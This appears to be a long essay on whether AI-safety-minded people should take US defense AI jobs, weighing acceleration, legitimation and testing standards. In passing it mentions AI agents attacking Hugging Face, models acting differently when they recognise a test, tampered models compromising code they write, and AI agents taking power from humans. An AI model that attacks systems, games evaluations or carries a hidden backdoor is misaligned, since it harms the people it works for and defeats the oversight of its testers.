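Federal employees told 80,000 Hours that they were rarely responsible for anything remarkably good. More often, they thought they had helped by preventing a policy that would have done unintended harm. The charity expects the same in AI policy and finds this encouraging, because an official can do good without launching anything.

It is plausible that one official in a large bureaucracy can block a bad policy more easily than she can pass a good one. Suppose five offices have to agree to a new rule on the use of AI in targeting. An official who wants a good rule must win over all five, but if she spots a serious flaw in a proposed rule, she may need to persuade only her own boss to withhold agreement. The other four offices can block the safety rules she proposes just as easily.

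There appears to be no documented case of someone from the AI safety community using a defense or national-security job to stop a harmful military AI policy. This isn't strong evidence that such jobs lack that influence, because a policy that never took effect leaves little public record, particularly if the discussions were classified. Still, applicants have little evidence that a job would let them do this.

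### Being there when a crisis comes

A policy window is a period when a crisis, a discovery or even a single article suddenly makes policy change possible. 80,000 Hours gives the September 11 attacks as an example. President Bush signed an order freezing the assets of designated terrorist organisations 12 days later, and Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, after about six weeks. Officials working at that speed have little time to look for new advisers. Many people think the PATRIOT Act went too far, so a policy window does not necessarily lead to good policy.

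COVID-19 is the best documented case of specialists gaining influence in this way. According to the 80,000 Hours guide, the pandemic turned long-time biosecurity specialists into trusted advisers on major decisions almost overnight. The guide doesn't name them or say that they already worked for the government, so the case supports becoming an expert before a crisis more than taking a government job before one.

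The Institute for Law & AI wants the government to be able to bring in outside technical experts during an AI emergency. If that worked, a university researcher could help without having spent ten years in the civil service. A civil servant would still have an advantage in a classified crisis, because she would already have a clearance and know whom to call.

The 2026 elections may have made it easier to pass AI legislation. Wiblin says in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats will have at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 and 67, so he doubts that strong stand-alone rules can pass yet. He is more hopeful about measures that both parties already support and about provisions in must-pass bills. An armed services committee aide might be useful in working on those provisions.

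Wiblin thinks a meaningful slowdown will probably require another shock at least as big as the Hugging Face hacks, in which OpenAI's agents attacked a company that hosts AI models. He says in a summary on the 80,000 Hours blog that what happens then will depend on "the ideas lying around".

Someone also has to have the right idea. 80,000 Hours cites the opioid laws that Congress passed in 2016 and 2018 with broad public support. Deaths kept rising through 2022, partly because the laws dealt mainly with prescriptions while illegally made fentanyl was driving the increase. An official with a rule ready for today's AI systems could make the same mistake.

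### Buying safer systems

The national-security review that 80,000 Hours published in late 2026 prominently features the argument that officials can use defense spending to get safer models from AI companies.

This would take several steps. An official might write a requirement that a planning tool record every source it used, so that a human could check its advice. The department would have to keep the requirement in the contract when the supplier complained about the cost, and then test whether the tool met it. The purchase would affect AI in general only if the supplier also put the feature into products for its other customers. It might do so because maintaining one version is cheaper than two, but it could also build a separate military version and leave its other products unchanged.

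In a footnote to its 2025 guide, 80,000 Hours observed that the government is the largest or only customer in some industries, and that it can decide which companies succeed by choosing which fighter jets or intelligence software to buy. 80,000 Hours thought this influence might be weaker in AI, though still considerable in defense AI, cybersecurity and government cloud services.

Purchasing probably gives an official more influence over specialised military systems than over the general models that the advisers worry about most. A firm that sells only targeting software can hardly refuse a condition set by the Pentagon, while a company with millions of commercial customers can turn down the contract.

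Defense purchases from AI companies are easy to find. For example, ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with security clearances, reported that the Pentagon's chief digital office had awarded OpenAI a prototype agreement for national security. But there seems to be no documented case of a defense purchase leading an AI company to add a safety feature to a general model. Until there is one, the argument that officials could have influence through purchasing remains a reasonable theory. The same theory implies that a buyer can ask for fewer safeguards, and an official who opposed that request might have to go against her own department's wishes.

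### If the government just buys its AI

Some years before the Pentagon began buying frontier models (the most capable general AI systems), a sceptic raised a related objection with Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher. The sceptic doubted that governments would become leading developers of AI. The sceptic argued that governments had to master nuclear technology to build nuclear weapons, but could buy AI weapons from contractors. Economic competition also gave them more reason to invest in domestic AI companies than to develop AI themselves. If the sceptic was right, a government career might leave someone far from the important decisions.

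Garfinkel was still fairly positive about government careers. He expected governments to become much more active if AI began to pose very serious security threats. He noted that private actors can't create binding safety regulations or forge international agreements on their own, and he expected states to be heavily involved if any important institutions or design decisions for AI became permanent. This is a good argument for government careers as a whole, but it is less helpful on defense, because most of the people who write safety regulations or negotiate treaties work elsewhere.

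The sceptic also doubted that working on AI was the best way to reduce the risk of a devastating war, and suspected that effective altruists had come up with the link between AI and war as an extra reason to work on AI. This doubt matters for someone whose main fear is war, since they might do more good in diplomacy or arms control.

The purchases since 2025 show that the sceptic was right about where the technology would come from. In an interview that 80,000 Hours republished, Jake Sullivan, national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, similarly called AI the first technology with such profound national-security uses "that the government really had very little to do with".

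But the purchases weaken the sceptic's conclusion, because a department that buys a model still has to decide what to use it for, how to test it and when to keep it out of an operation. CNAS lists possible uses including intelligence analysis and support for cyber operations and military planning. On a panel recorded in Aspen Security Forum's *Cracking the Code*, Tarun Chhabra said people had not thought enough about how to use AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) in war. An official who joins while those decisions are open could affect them even if she has no say in how the company trains the model.

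The purchases also create influential jobs on the seller's side. UCLA School of Law's *Katrina Mulligan '07 on artificial intelligence and the future of national security* (2026) describes a lawyer who spent nearly 20 years in senior roles at the Defense Department, the Justice Department and the National Security Council. She then became OpenAI's first head of national security policy and partnerships, where she helps shape how the military and intelligence agencies use AI. So part of the influence the sceptic thought officials would lack may belong to former officials, which makes a government job look better as career capital than as a long-term career.

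### If most entrants change nothing

80,000 Hours itself says the typical entrant will have little impact. To have a large impact, an official would need to be in the right place at the right time with the right expertise, and to foresee which action would help. AI would also need to have major benefits or dangers, and there would have to be turning points at which a decision had lasting effects. Countries' difficulties in coordinating with one another would need to be solvable, but not so easily that the countries would solve them anyway.

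The charity thinks rare successes could justify the gamble. Suppose 20 of 200 entrants reach senior posts, and only two of those 20 ever face a decision that matters. If those two prevent a disaster, it may have been reasonable for the other 198 to spend their careers this way.

This works only if the rare large effects are good on balance, and an official powerful enough to prevent a disaster could also help to cause one. Even someone present at a turning point might not know what to do. In another footnote, the charity says that a smart, motivated person would plausibly have struggled to make the industrial revolution go better in the long run without hindsight. But it adds that officials may still be able to recognise and stop something obviously bad. For most applicants, that is probably a more realistic aim than shaping how the whole technology develops.

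### If caring about the future doesn't help

The last premise, that the entrant would make better decisions than a replacement, is probably the weakest. Even 80,000 Hours isn't sure how much concern for the long term helps.

AI safety people may bring knowledge as well as concern. Someone who has studied how models can behave differently when they recognise a test might reject an evaluation that a capable generalist would accept. But an engineer with the same training and no interest in the long term would reject it too, so the difference would come from the knowledge, not the concern. Concern would matter more when objecting was personally risky, for example if a commander wanted the system next month and the only person with doubts was due for promotion.

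Critics of the AI safety community think its members could do these jobs worse than the people who would otherwise be hired. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, adopting AI faster by lowering safety and security thresholds could leave the US military at a disadvantage against China. Unreliable AI could cause deadly mistakes, and adversaries could exploit its weaknesses. An experienced defense safety engineer who held AI to the same standards as any other military system might prevent more harm than a newcomer who thought mainly about superintelligence.

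Both sides could be right about different vacancies. An AI safety researcher would probably be an improvement over a salesman from the company that makes the system. But if the other finalist has spent 20 years testing aircraft software, the researcher might do more good by leaving the job to that person.

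## Estimating the harm a job could do

Someone who does a defense job better than the next candidate may do the harmful parts of it better too. 80,000 Hours rates the risk of accidental harm as higher in US government work than in most other AI governance careers, but doesn't estimate its size. An applicant can assess the risk in more detail by asking what would have to happen for each harm to occur.

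### Getting military AI into use sooner

An engineer might join an office that is adapting a commercial language model to translate intercepted messages. The office is short of engineers, and her help lets it finish in nine months instead of fifteen. Analysts then use the tool, with its mistakes, for an extra six months. The harm depends on what would have happened during those six months without her. If testers would have spent them finding mistranslations, the department loses that testing. If the project would have sat in a queue, no testing is lost, and the harm is limited to the mistakes from six more months of use.

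80,000 Hours has written about acceleration mainly in connection with AI companies, most fully in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in August 2024). The charity thinks most jobs at these companies speed up progress towards transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake society. While nobody knows how to build such AI safely, it considers avoiding jobs where this is a primary effect a reasonable rule of thumb. It thinks training ever larger models probably contributes most to this progress, and adapting finished models or building applications contributes less.

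The engineer's job is probably acceptable by that rule. She isn't making the underlying model more capable, although the supplier can spend money from the contract on its next one. But a mistranslated message could get someone killed, and the rule doesn't cover that. People who worry mainly about catastrophes can easily miss this kind of harm. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) complain in *Mind the Gap* that debate about the military dangers of large general-purpose models has concentrated on whether they could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They say this has drawn attention away from the systems that armed forces already use for surveillance and finding targets.

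Routine jobs can also contribute to harm. The AI Now Institute's *AI admin tools pose a threat to national security* lists coding, data processing and IT support among the tasks the US military has quietly handed to AI models, and warns that even these can put defense infrastructure at risk. For instance, if an attacker has tampered with a model, every military system it writes code for may be vulnerable.

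Safety research can also speed up AI development. 80,000 Hours gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers widely regard it as an alignment technique, but it also made models more useful and so arguably accelerated the whole field. *Some Comments on Recent AI Safety Developments*, a 2024 forum post, argues that because the technique rewards whatever the raters prefer, an army could use it to produce a model that writes cyberweapons instead of refusing to. The writer expects militaries to secretly use most new alignment methods for such models too. This is a guess about classified work, and outsiders can't check it. If it's right, alignment researchers who don't work for the Pentagon still help it when they publish.

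Many people in defense would count acceleration as a benefit. Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense for policy, argued in a statement published on Senator Chuck Schumer's website that the Pentagon should adopt responsible AI faster. She feared that China would otherwise build a military whose speed the United States couldn't match. If she is right, the engineer's six months might help deter a war. Her argument is strongest for tools that work, so it gives the Pentagon little reason to rush a translator that its testers haven't finished checking.

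### What a rival concludes

80,000 Hours' 2023 article on US policy lists government research spending, visa restrictions on AI specialists and controls on foreign investment in AI start-ups among the issues that affect AI races. An official could therefore make a race worse by drafting a visa rule, even without working on weapons. The charity warned that "some types of government involvement" could have this effect but didn't say which.

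In the usual story, the Pentagon announces a large AI contract. Chinese officials conclude that the United States wants a decisive lead and tell their own developers to hurry. US officials then cite the Chinese effort to justify the next contract. *Some Comments on Recent AI Safety Developments* makes a similar argument about AI companies' military deals. An August 2025 update noted that xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all made deals with the US military, and that xAI's was worth $200 million. The writer thought other powers would draw their own conclusions from these deals even if the military never built anything more dangerous than the commercial models. The post gives no evidence of what Chinese officials concluded.

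Julian Gewirtz, who was senior director for China and Taiwan on President Biden's National Security Council, said in an interview summarised by 80,000 Hours that nothing in roughly the past year had influenced Beijing's view of AI risk more than Anthropic's model Claude Mythos. He said it sharpened an old concern about American cyber capabilities. That suggests Chinese officials pay more attention to what American companies can build than to whom the Pentagon hires. Gewirtz also thought that if the United States regulated AI at home, Beijing would see the sacrifice involved as a sign that Washington took the risks seriously. An official who helped to bring in such rules might therefore ease the race. But Gewirtz admitted that outsiders can see very little of the Chinese government's thinking.

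A single engineer makes no visible difference to the Pentagon's budget. A rival might notice a new programme or a famous recruit, but is unlikely to notice a new analyst. Advisers should be more careful than applicants because they may influence hundreds of people, and that many recruits could enable programmes that a rival would notice.

### Reputations

An employee can legitimize a project in the eyes of people who know their reputation. Suppose a general must decide whether to let a brigade use a tool that recommends targets. The test results are mixed, but an aide mentions that a well-known alignment researcher worked on it, and the general approves. The researcher may have worked only on the user interface, or may have objected in a memo the general never saw. The harm occurs only if the general would otherwise have held the tool back. A recent graduate has no such reputation, though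 a department could still boast that it employs people from the AI safety community.

80,000 Hours mentions this danger in half a sentence of the summary of its national-security review. Its earlier warning about suggesting that someone has the risks under control includes implicit messages, so it could apply even to an employee who says nothing in public.

Critics had already made the same complaint about AI companies. Commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of 80,000 Hours' 2023 review of AI lab jobs, one reader wrote that effective altruists had "contributed massively to the safety-washing of the big AI companies". The reader compared the question of whether to take such jobs to asking whether to work at an oil company, or on the Manhattan Project after a calculation that the first bomb had a 10% chance of igniting the atmosphere. Another commenter defended the review, replying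 that it was unclear whether advances in AI were harmful overall and that a careful AI company might greatly reduce the risk of a catastrophe. This defence works less well for weapons, because people don't expect a careful maker of targeting tools to reduce that risk.

None of these writers names a deployment that went ahead because of somebody's good reputation. Legitimation currently has about as much evidence behind it as the idea that defense purchases lead companies to build safer models. Both ideas are plausible, and an adviser who takes one seriously should take the other seriously too.

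People can also damage a reputation that others depend on. The 2023 policy article told readers to be honest, avoid any scheming, and keep track of where each piece of confidential information came from. In its review of lab jobs, 80,000 Hours added that someone who argues badly for caution may convince colleagues that the case for caution is weak. In a defense office, a false alarm could easily do this. If an analyst reports that a logistics model is deceiving its users and testers find only an ordinary software bug, the commander may ignore a later, correct warning from someone else.

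80,000 Hours' review of government work says readers should ideally rule out actions that could have a very bad effect, build expertise and a network in their field, and take on projects that match their abilities and influence. Expertise, a network and well-matched projects should prevent some false alarms. Ruling out very harmful actions is hard in a weapons office, where approving a tool and blocking it could both lead to deaths. None of these precautions does much to address legitimation.

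### Does one standard apply to companies and the Pentagon?

80,000 Hours has a general article on whether it might be wrong to take a job that causes serious harm, even if the good would outweigh it. In 2023 the organization said it was "really unclear" how jobs that advance AI fitted into this framework. It guessed that it should sometimes recommend such jobs, but said it could easily change its mind.

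Even so, it developed fairly detailed advice for people considering AI companies. It separates jobs aimed at reducing risk, such as safety research and information security, from jobs that mainly help the company succeed. In the 2023 version, it told readers not to take some technical jobs, such as training very large models more efficiently, unless they felt "awesome" about the company as a force for good. It suggested they save enough to live on for at least 6 to 12 months so that they could leave. The charity also warns that high pay and colleagues' attitudes can change people's views without any good argument. 80,000 Hours and Koehler (2024), announcing the updated version on a forum, said that events over the previous year had made the charity more concerned about these jobs, but that its verdict was still "it's complicated".

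The 80,000 Hours review of government work has less of this detail and is based on a less thorough investigation than the company review, which drew on three surveys of experts. Its specific caution about the Defense Department is one clause long. The national-security summary has no guidance on which jobs to avoid and no question about whether the reader trusts the people who would use the work.

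The charity therefore worries about harm from both kinds of employer but gives company applicants much more help in judging it. Part of the difference is reasonable, because the government review also covers civilian jobs unrelated to weapons, and a company trying to build transformative AI is a more direct source of the catastrophe the charity fears most. But most of the company advice would work for defense jobs with small changes. An applicant could ask whether the main effect of a job is to find faults or to get systems into use, how the office's leaders treat bad test results, and whether she could afford to resign. She would have to ask about the leaders again after each presidential election.

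The rule about transformative AI is the exception, because it was designed for a different harm. 80,000 Hours has not proposed an equivalent rule for defense, but one might be to avoid work whose main effect is to field systems before anyone has tested them properly.

### How talk of safety might make weapons less safe

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute make a more radical criticism in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They argue that companies and AI safety organisations use the ideas of an arms race with China and the risk of human extinction to justify military AI that falls below established safety standards. If they are right, the harm comes partly from the reasoning that leads people in AI safety to consider these jobs.

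Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis, separated measuring a risk from deciding whether to accept it. He thought experts should do the measuring, and that in a democracy their role ended there. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit close to the risks people accept in daily life, about 100 deaths a year for every million people. Once a society agrees on a limit like this, engineers can check a design against it.

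Engineers also use such limits for individual systems. On one standard scale, equipment at the lowest safety level may fail 1% to 10% of the times someone needs it, and equipment at the highest level may fail no more than 0.01% of the time. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

According to Khlaaf and West, AI companies have kept this vocabulary but changed what it means. A safety case is meant to show that a system meets a target, but Google DeepMind's safety framework uses one to help set the target. Other proposals include the claim that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe" but don't define a catastrophe or specify how small the chance must be. Khlaaf and West also think that doing well on tests of general ability, such as puzzles, is not a good reason to trust a model with military targets. Aviation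 regulators, by comparison, certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements.

The race and extinction arguments then supply a reason to accept the lower standard, because a few ordinary failures can seem acceptable if China might get ahead and humanity's survival may be at stake. For the race argument, the paper cites, among others, a newspaper article co-written by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a magazine essay by Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt. Officials who see familiar safety terms may then approve systems that have "only a veneer of safety". This is also legitimation, but it happens through language and doesn't require anyone from the AI safety community to join the Pentagon. In a statement released by the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf said that the people pushing for military AI were putting life-or-death decisions "in the hands of those with little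 public accountability".

The paper's American example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate general-purpose models for defense. Khlaaf and West say that it tested capabilities instead of using traditional safety methods, and that it ended with the creation of a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". They also describe how the Israeli military used such models in Gaza to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, although the models are known to be inaccurate in Arabic. In another case, an algorithm used mobile phone data to estimate how many civilians a strike might affect, without accounting for phones that were switched off or children who had none.

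These cases are good evidence that armed forces use badly tested AI, but much weaker evidence that the AI safety community is to blame. An algorithm that counts phones has nothing to do with fears of superintelligence, and the paper doesn't show that such fears influenced the Israeli military. It also groups company executives with safety organisations, though their interests often differ. Vice President JD Vance, whom the paper quotes, wanted to speed up AI and dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", so he hardly needed the safety community's arguments. Khlaaf and West reply that he could dismiss safety so easily because AI companies had detached the word from its old meaning, which included the reliable power plants he was calling for.

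### The best reply for an adviser

An adviser could start by agreeing with Khlaaf and West's engineering argument. They want test and evaluation designed for each use and judged against limits that society has chosen. They don't ask people to boycott the military, and somebody has to do this work. The testing job at Fort Belvoir on Effective Altruism's job board is at least close to it. If the Pentagon is replacing proper tests with general benchmarks, it needs good testers even more.

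The adviser could also point out that people can worry about extinction without wanting a race. In a 2020 comment to the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, the Future of Life Institute and two other organisations concerned with AI risk wrote that great-power competition "cannot be the sole focus" of American thinking about AI and national security. They asked for the agencies that build and use AI to be transparent and accountable. Even Hendrycks and Schmidt are hard to describe simply as advocates of racing, because *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that destabilising AI developments could make war between great powers more likely.

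Capability tests also look for things that traditional tests can miss. A traditional test of a translation tool measures how often it mistranslates in field conditions. It may not reveal that the underlying model can break into other computers, because it only tests translation. In April 2025 Khlaaf and West could call such dangers speculative, but that was much harder by late 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. A military that buys general-purpose models needs both kinds of test, and Khlaaf and West accept that capability tests can be constructive when people design them with systematic safety methods.

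The problem of skills is harder to answer. An AI safety researcher experienced in red-teaming (trying to provoke a model into harmful answers) might bring to the Pentagon the methods that the critics object to. She would first need to learn how weapons engineers analyse hazards and run field tests. The first course that 80,000 Hours recommends in its government review is six days of full-time study on AI governance, so it won't teach her that. A tester also can't decide how many deaths are acceptable. Khlaaf and West want legislatures, courts and civil society to decide that, so a congressional aide would have a larger role in the decision than an engineer.

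### If someone else would do it anyway

In its company review, 80,000 Hours rates as fairly weak the common argument that a harmful job is defensible because somebody else would take it. An employer that offers someone a job probably expects that person to do it better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. More applicants also mean more work gets done overall. The charity adds that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be given much weight, and that common sense gives people a strong reason not to do harmful work themselves even if it would happen without them.

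The first two points apply to the Pentagon, where AI staff are scarce. Scarcity also makes it hard for an adviser to claim that a recruit would have a lot of influence but barely speed up the work. The fewer people who can do the job, the more she may do of both. The two claims are compatible only if she differs from her replacement in a particular way, for example by coding at the same speed but being more willing to report a failed test.

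An applicant can leave some harms out of her estimate because they would happen whoever took the job. If the other finalist would finish the translation tool just as quickly, the applicant doesn't speed it up by accepting. The other finalist may then take a similar job elsewhere and speed up something else, although that effect is almost impossible to trace. A rival country would also react to the Pentagon's budget in mostly the same way whoever got the job.

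A famous safety researcher could do harm by accepting a job even if an unknown engineer would otherwise have done the same work equally well. The researcher's reputation for caring about safety can make the work seem more legitimate, and the unknown engineer has no such reputation. The researcher's mistakes could also discredit the AI safety community, which can only happen when others associate the person who made them with the community.

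### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A well-known AI safety researcher is offered a job testing a tool that recommends targets. She measures each outcome by the number of serious failures, such as a strike on the wrong building, in the tool's first five years, and compares it with the number if the post were left empty.

Her tests would prevent 12 failures, and the other finalist's would prevent six. But testing also clears the tool for use sooner, and the extra months of use would cause five failures with her in the job and three with him. Finally, there is a 10% chance that her reputation persuades a second command to adopt the tool without testing it, which would cause 20 failures. The expected legitimation cost is 10% of 20, or two. He is unknown, so he has no such cost. The calculation is:

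Net effect = extra benefit over the replacement − extra harm over the replacement − legitimation cost

Net effect = (12 − 6) − (5 − 3) − 2 = +2

By this estimate she should accept, because she would prevent two more failures than he would. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Extra benefit | Extra harm | Legitimation cost | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
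| Original numbers | 6 | 2 | 2 | +2 |
| The post would otherwise stay empty | 12 | 5 | 2 | +5 |
| The other finalist would clear the tool just as quickly | 6 | 0 | 2 | +4 |
| Her reputation has a 30% chance of persuading the second command | 6 | 2 | 6 | −2 |

If her reputation has a 20% chance of persuading the second command, taking the job makes no difference overall, and above 20% she does more harm than good. Nobody has evidence to show whether the true chance is closer to 10% or 30%. She would also do more harm than good if her rival's tests would have prevented more than eight failures, but she can at least ask the office what kind of person usually gets the job. She can also try to reduce the harm her reputation could do, for instance by accepting only if the office records her objections where other commands will see them.

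Someone who agrees with Flournoy might count earlier use as a benefit, because a faster military could deter an attack. The extra harm would then shrink or become a benefit, while the harm from legitimation would stay the same.

The example also leaves out the risk of AI catastrophe, which is the main reason someone from the AI safety community would consider the job. Suppose each failure kills one person, and the job changes the chance of a catastrophe killing all 8 billion people by one in a billion. That is eight expected deaths, four times the net benefit in the example. If the job lowers the chance, the case for accepting becomes much stronger, and if it raises the chance, the researcher should refuse. She can't measure a change that small, or even tell whether the job raises or lowers the chance.

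Some people would refuse the job whatever the estimated total. They may think it wrong to help choose targets with a tool they expect to kill the wrong people, even if it would kill more of the wrong people without their help.

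## Comparing offices and roles

An estimate like the one for the targeting tool has to be about a particular job. Most published advice names only offices, so an applicant has to find out what each office does and then look at its vacancies.

### The offices on the lists

The most detailed list of offices is in the 2023 article on US AI policy. 80,000 Hours drew it up after talking to several people who knew Washington and AI, and called it a guess. It didn't explain each choice, but the offices' work suggests the reasons. The table covers the offices closest to national security.

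| Body | Work that bears on AI | Named again in the 2026 review? |
|---|---|---|
| CDAO | Spreads the use of AI through the Defense Department | No |
| Emerging Capabilities Policy Office | Handles policy for the extra reviews that certain weapons must pass | No |
| DARPA | Funds early research for the military | No |
| Defense Technology Security Administration | Advises on which sensitive technology companies may sell abroad | No |
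| IARPA | Funds early research for the intelligence agencies | No |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Intercepts foreign communications and helps to secure government systems | No |
| National Security Council (NSC) | Coordinates national-security policy across agencies | Yes |
| Armed services committees | Oversee the military, including its weapons and purchasing | Yes |
| Intelligence committees | Oversee the intelligence agencies and follow AI competition with China | Yes |
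| Appropriations committees | Control funding for defense and civilian AI programmes | Yes |

In the 2026 review, 80,000 Hours recommends looking at the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies but names no offices inside them. The CDAO was still recruiting under that name in 2026. But the 2023 list is more than three years old, and 80,000 Hours warns that its advice about particular agencies goes out of date quickly. Anyone planning a career around the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office should first check that it still exists and does the same work. 80,000 Hours sends readers to Emerging Tech Policy Careers for profiles of institutions, but those can be out of date too.

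80,000 Hours chose the offices for their influence, so an applicant can't infer anything about harm from the list. It includes offices that slow the spread of a technology and offices that speed it up. For example, an official at the technology security administration might spend a week arguing against the sale of an advanced sensor to a foreign buyer, while someone at the CDAO tries to get an AI tool to more units.

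80,000 Hours listed 16 congressional committees in 2023, but its 2026 review lists only 10 committees and one subcommittee. It dropped the committees on foreign affairs, homeland security, energy and banking, and kept those that oversee defense and intelligence. It also thinks people underrate the appropriations committees. An aide there could put money into testing military AI without persuading Congress to pass a new safety law.

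80,000 Hours generally prefers the Senate to the House, committees to the offices of individual members, and the majority party to the minority. After the 2026 elections, that means the most influential committee jobs will mostly go to Democrats, while political appointments at the Pentagon will still go to people acceptable to a Republican president. Few applicants can choose freely between these two kinds of job, because even a past donation can associate someone with one party.

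The National Security Council (NSC) is one of five White House offices that the charity guesses would be especially good for AI policy. Its jobs are also among the hardest to get. They often go to people who have known senior officials for years, so the NSC is a better goal for later in a career than for a first job.

Government officials whom 80,000 Hours interviewed for the 2023 article suggested choosing a boss instead of an office. They recommended finding someone who was rising fast and might become the most senior official in the field, earning that person's trust, and becoming indispensable. They thought this could lead to a large impact faster than almost any other route. The approach is also risky because it depends on one person's career, and an assistant whose boss leaves with the president may have to start again.

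### Joining the military or starting at the bottom

80,000 Hours advises against joining the military as a quick way into AI policy, but it makes exceptions for people who have already served. It thinks the route is more promising for someone who went to an elite academy such as West Point or has reached the rank of O-3 (captain in the Army). This advice doesn't settle whether someone should become an officer for other reasons. A captain whose unit flies AI-guided drones makes decisions about their use that no policy analyst makes, although she has little say over which drones the Army buys.

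Slow promotion is also why the charity discourages entry-level jobs in the executive branch. In 2023 it suggested getting a law degree or a relevant master's first, to start higher up. It also preferred a junior job in Congress to a graduate job in an agency, because it thought people learned more and made better contacts in Congress. According to its 2025 guide, a strong congressional staffer can go from intern to an influential policy job in two or three years. That would suit someone who expects the important decisions to be made soon, provided they can stand low pay and weeks of 60 hours or more.

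Neither objection applies to every junior-sounding job. The testing job at Fort Belvoir, for example, is at grade 13 of 15 on the main federal pay scale, and whoever takes it would work on AI from the first day.

### From contractor to programme manager

A more promising way in for engineers and scientists is to work as a SETA contractor at DARPA or IARPA. The contractor might read research proposals, check a team's results and help organise reviews for a programme manager. The contractor can only advise the manager, a government employee who decides which teams get money. After a few years, the contractor knows how a programme runs and has met the people who hire managers. 80,000 Hours calls this a common stepping stone to the manager's job, but gives no figures for how many contractors become managers.

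Suppose a manager with $10 million a year wants a four-year programme on detecting AI models that somebody has tampered with. Once her superiors approve it, she can define the problem, split the money among five teams, test their work after 18 months and stop funding those that fail. Her $10 million is about 0.25% of DARPA's yearly budget, but $40 million over four years could support a lot of work on a problem that few others are funding.

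She has less control over how others use the results. Research on detecting tampering can also show an attacker which kinds are hardest to detect, and another office might use it to interfere with a rival's models. Still, a manager who can choose the subject has more freedom to avoid harmful work than an engineer who joins a project after someone else has set its goal.

### The CDAO as a hard case

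The CDAO is harder to judge than the research agencies because its purpose is speed. CDAO's *Careers*, an older recruitment page, said this purpose applied "from the boardroom to the battlefield". CDAO's *Chief AI Architect* was more emphatic in 2026, asking for a builder who understands that "the only measure of success is deployed capability in the hands of users".

The architect would still have real power over safety. She would make important technical decisions, build the systems that train and run models at scale, and lead engineers who work alongside military users. If she designed the shared platform to record every answer and let a commander switch off a faulty model immediately, every unit on the platform would get both features. A policy official might spend years trying to achieve the same result through a directive.

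Safeguards that delay deployment would be much harder to defend. If she wanted to hold back a planning tool for three months of field tests, her superiors would see the delay as failure, because they judge her by what is in use. They might allow an automated test that runs overnight, but probably not the three months. She also couldn't honestly take the job intending to slow the work down, and if her colleagues caught her stalling, she would soon have no influence.

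Other CDAO jobs leave more room for caution. The policy and strategy analyst could help write rules on testing, which might also become a larger part of the office's work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes a federal benchmarking hub, which the CDAO would lead with the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. Whoever ran the hub could influence what every supplier has to demonstrate. That person would need to be able to tell general benchmarks from tests for a particular military use, since Khlaaf and West would presumably object if the former replaced the latter.

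There is a reasonable argument for putting safety-minded people where deployment is fastest, since mistakes there will reach the most users. The argument is strongest for someone who thinks the military should adopt AI and wants it to be reliable. Someone whose main fear is acceleration should probably turn down the architect's job, because to keep it she would have to ship at least as much as the other finalist, who would also be an experienced builder. A testing or policy post in the same office would be a better bet for her, if she could report bad results to someone whose own success doesn't depend on deployment.

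### Four advertisements compared

An applicant for any job can ask what the person hired would decide, what the work would speed up, and who else would do it. The answers are quite different for four jobs advertised in 2026.

The testing job at Fort Belvoir is with the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Security Software Engineer* (2026) advertises a job at the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre, where the engineer would help with adversarial machine learning, the study of how to make AI models fail. The other two jobs are at nonprofits in Washington. The Future of Life Institute's *AI & National Security Lead* would brief policymakers on catastrophic risks, and Palisade Research's *National Security Expert* would try to persuade the national-security community that AI agents could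 permanently take power from humans.

| Job | What the person decides | What the work could speed up | Who else might do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tester, Fort Belvoir | How to test a system and what to recommend | Approval of systems that pass | Anyone who meets the minimum requirements |
| AI security engineer, Carnegie Mellon | How to build a tool, but probably not what it is for | Military and intelligence use of AI, and attacks on rivals' AI | Another experienced security engineer |
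| Policy lead, Future of Life Institute | Which ideas to promote and, in part, which grants to make | A race, if officials mainly remember how powerful AI is | Someone else who already worries about catastrophic risks |
| National-security expert, Palisade Research | Which contacts to approach and what to tell them | A race, for the same reason | Few people with the same contacts |

The tester would choose the measurements, attack systems under realistic conditions and look for unlikely but serious failures. According to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's advertisement, she would then make recommendations to senior leaders, so she could warn them but not overrule them. The agency also wants her to follow safety standards for military systems, aircraft software and road vehicles. Those standards belong to the engineering tradition that Khlaaf and West accuse AI companies of abandoning,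 so the job addresses their criticism better than its title suggests.

It is hard to guess whom she would displace. The agency says it will only check that applicants meet the requirements, which include a suitable degree and a year of relevant experience at the grade below, and won't rank them in the traditional way. The runner-up could therefore be excellent or barely qualified. The agency may also fill further vacancies from the same advertisement, in which case she might displace nobody and add to the amount of testing.

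A more senior job would give her greater influence over the same kind of work. The Department of Defense's *Supervisory Data Scientist (AI)* is for the chief of an AI testing branch, also at Fort Belvoir and possibly at the same agency. The chief directs the testing of every AI system at the agency and must ensure they comply with the law and with policy on responsible AI. If a tester's warnings keep going unanswered, the chief is probably the person who can act on them.

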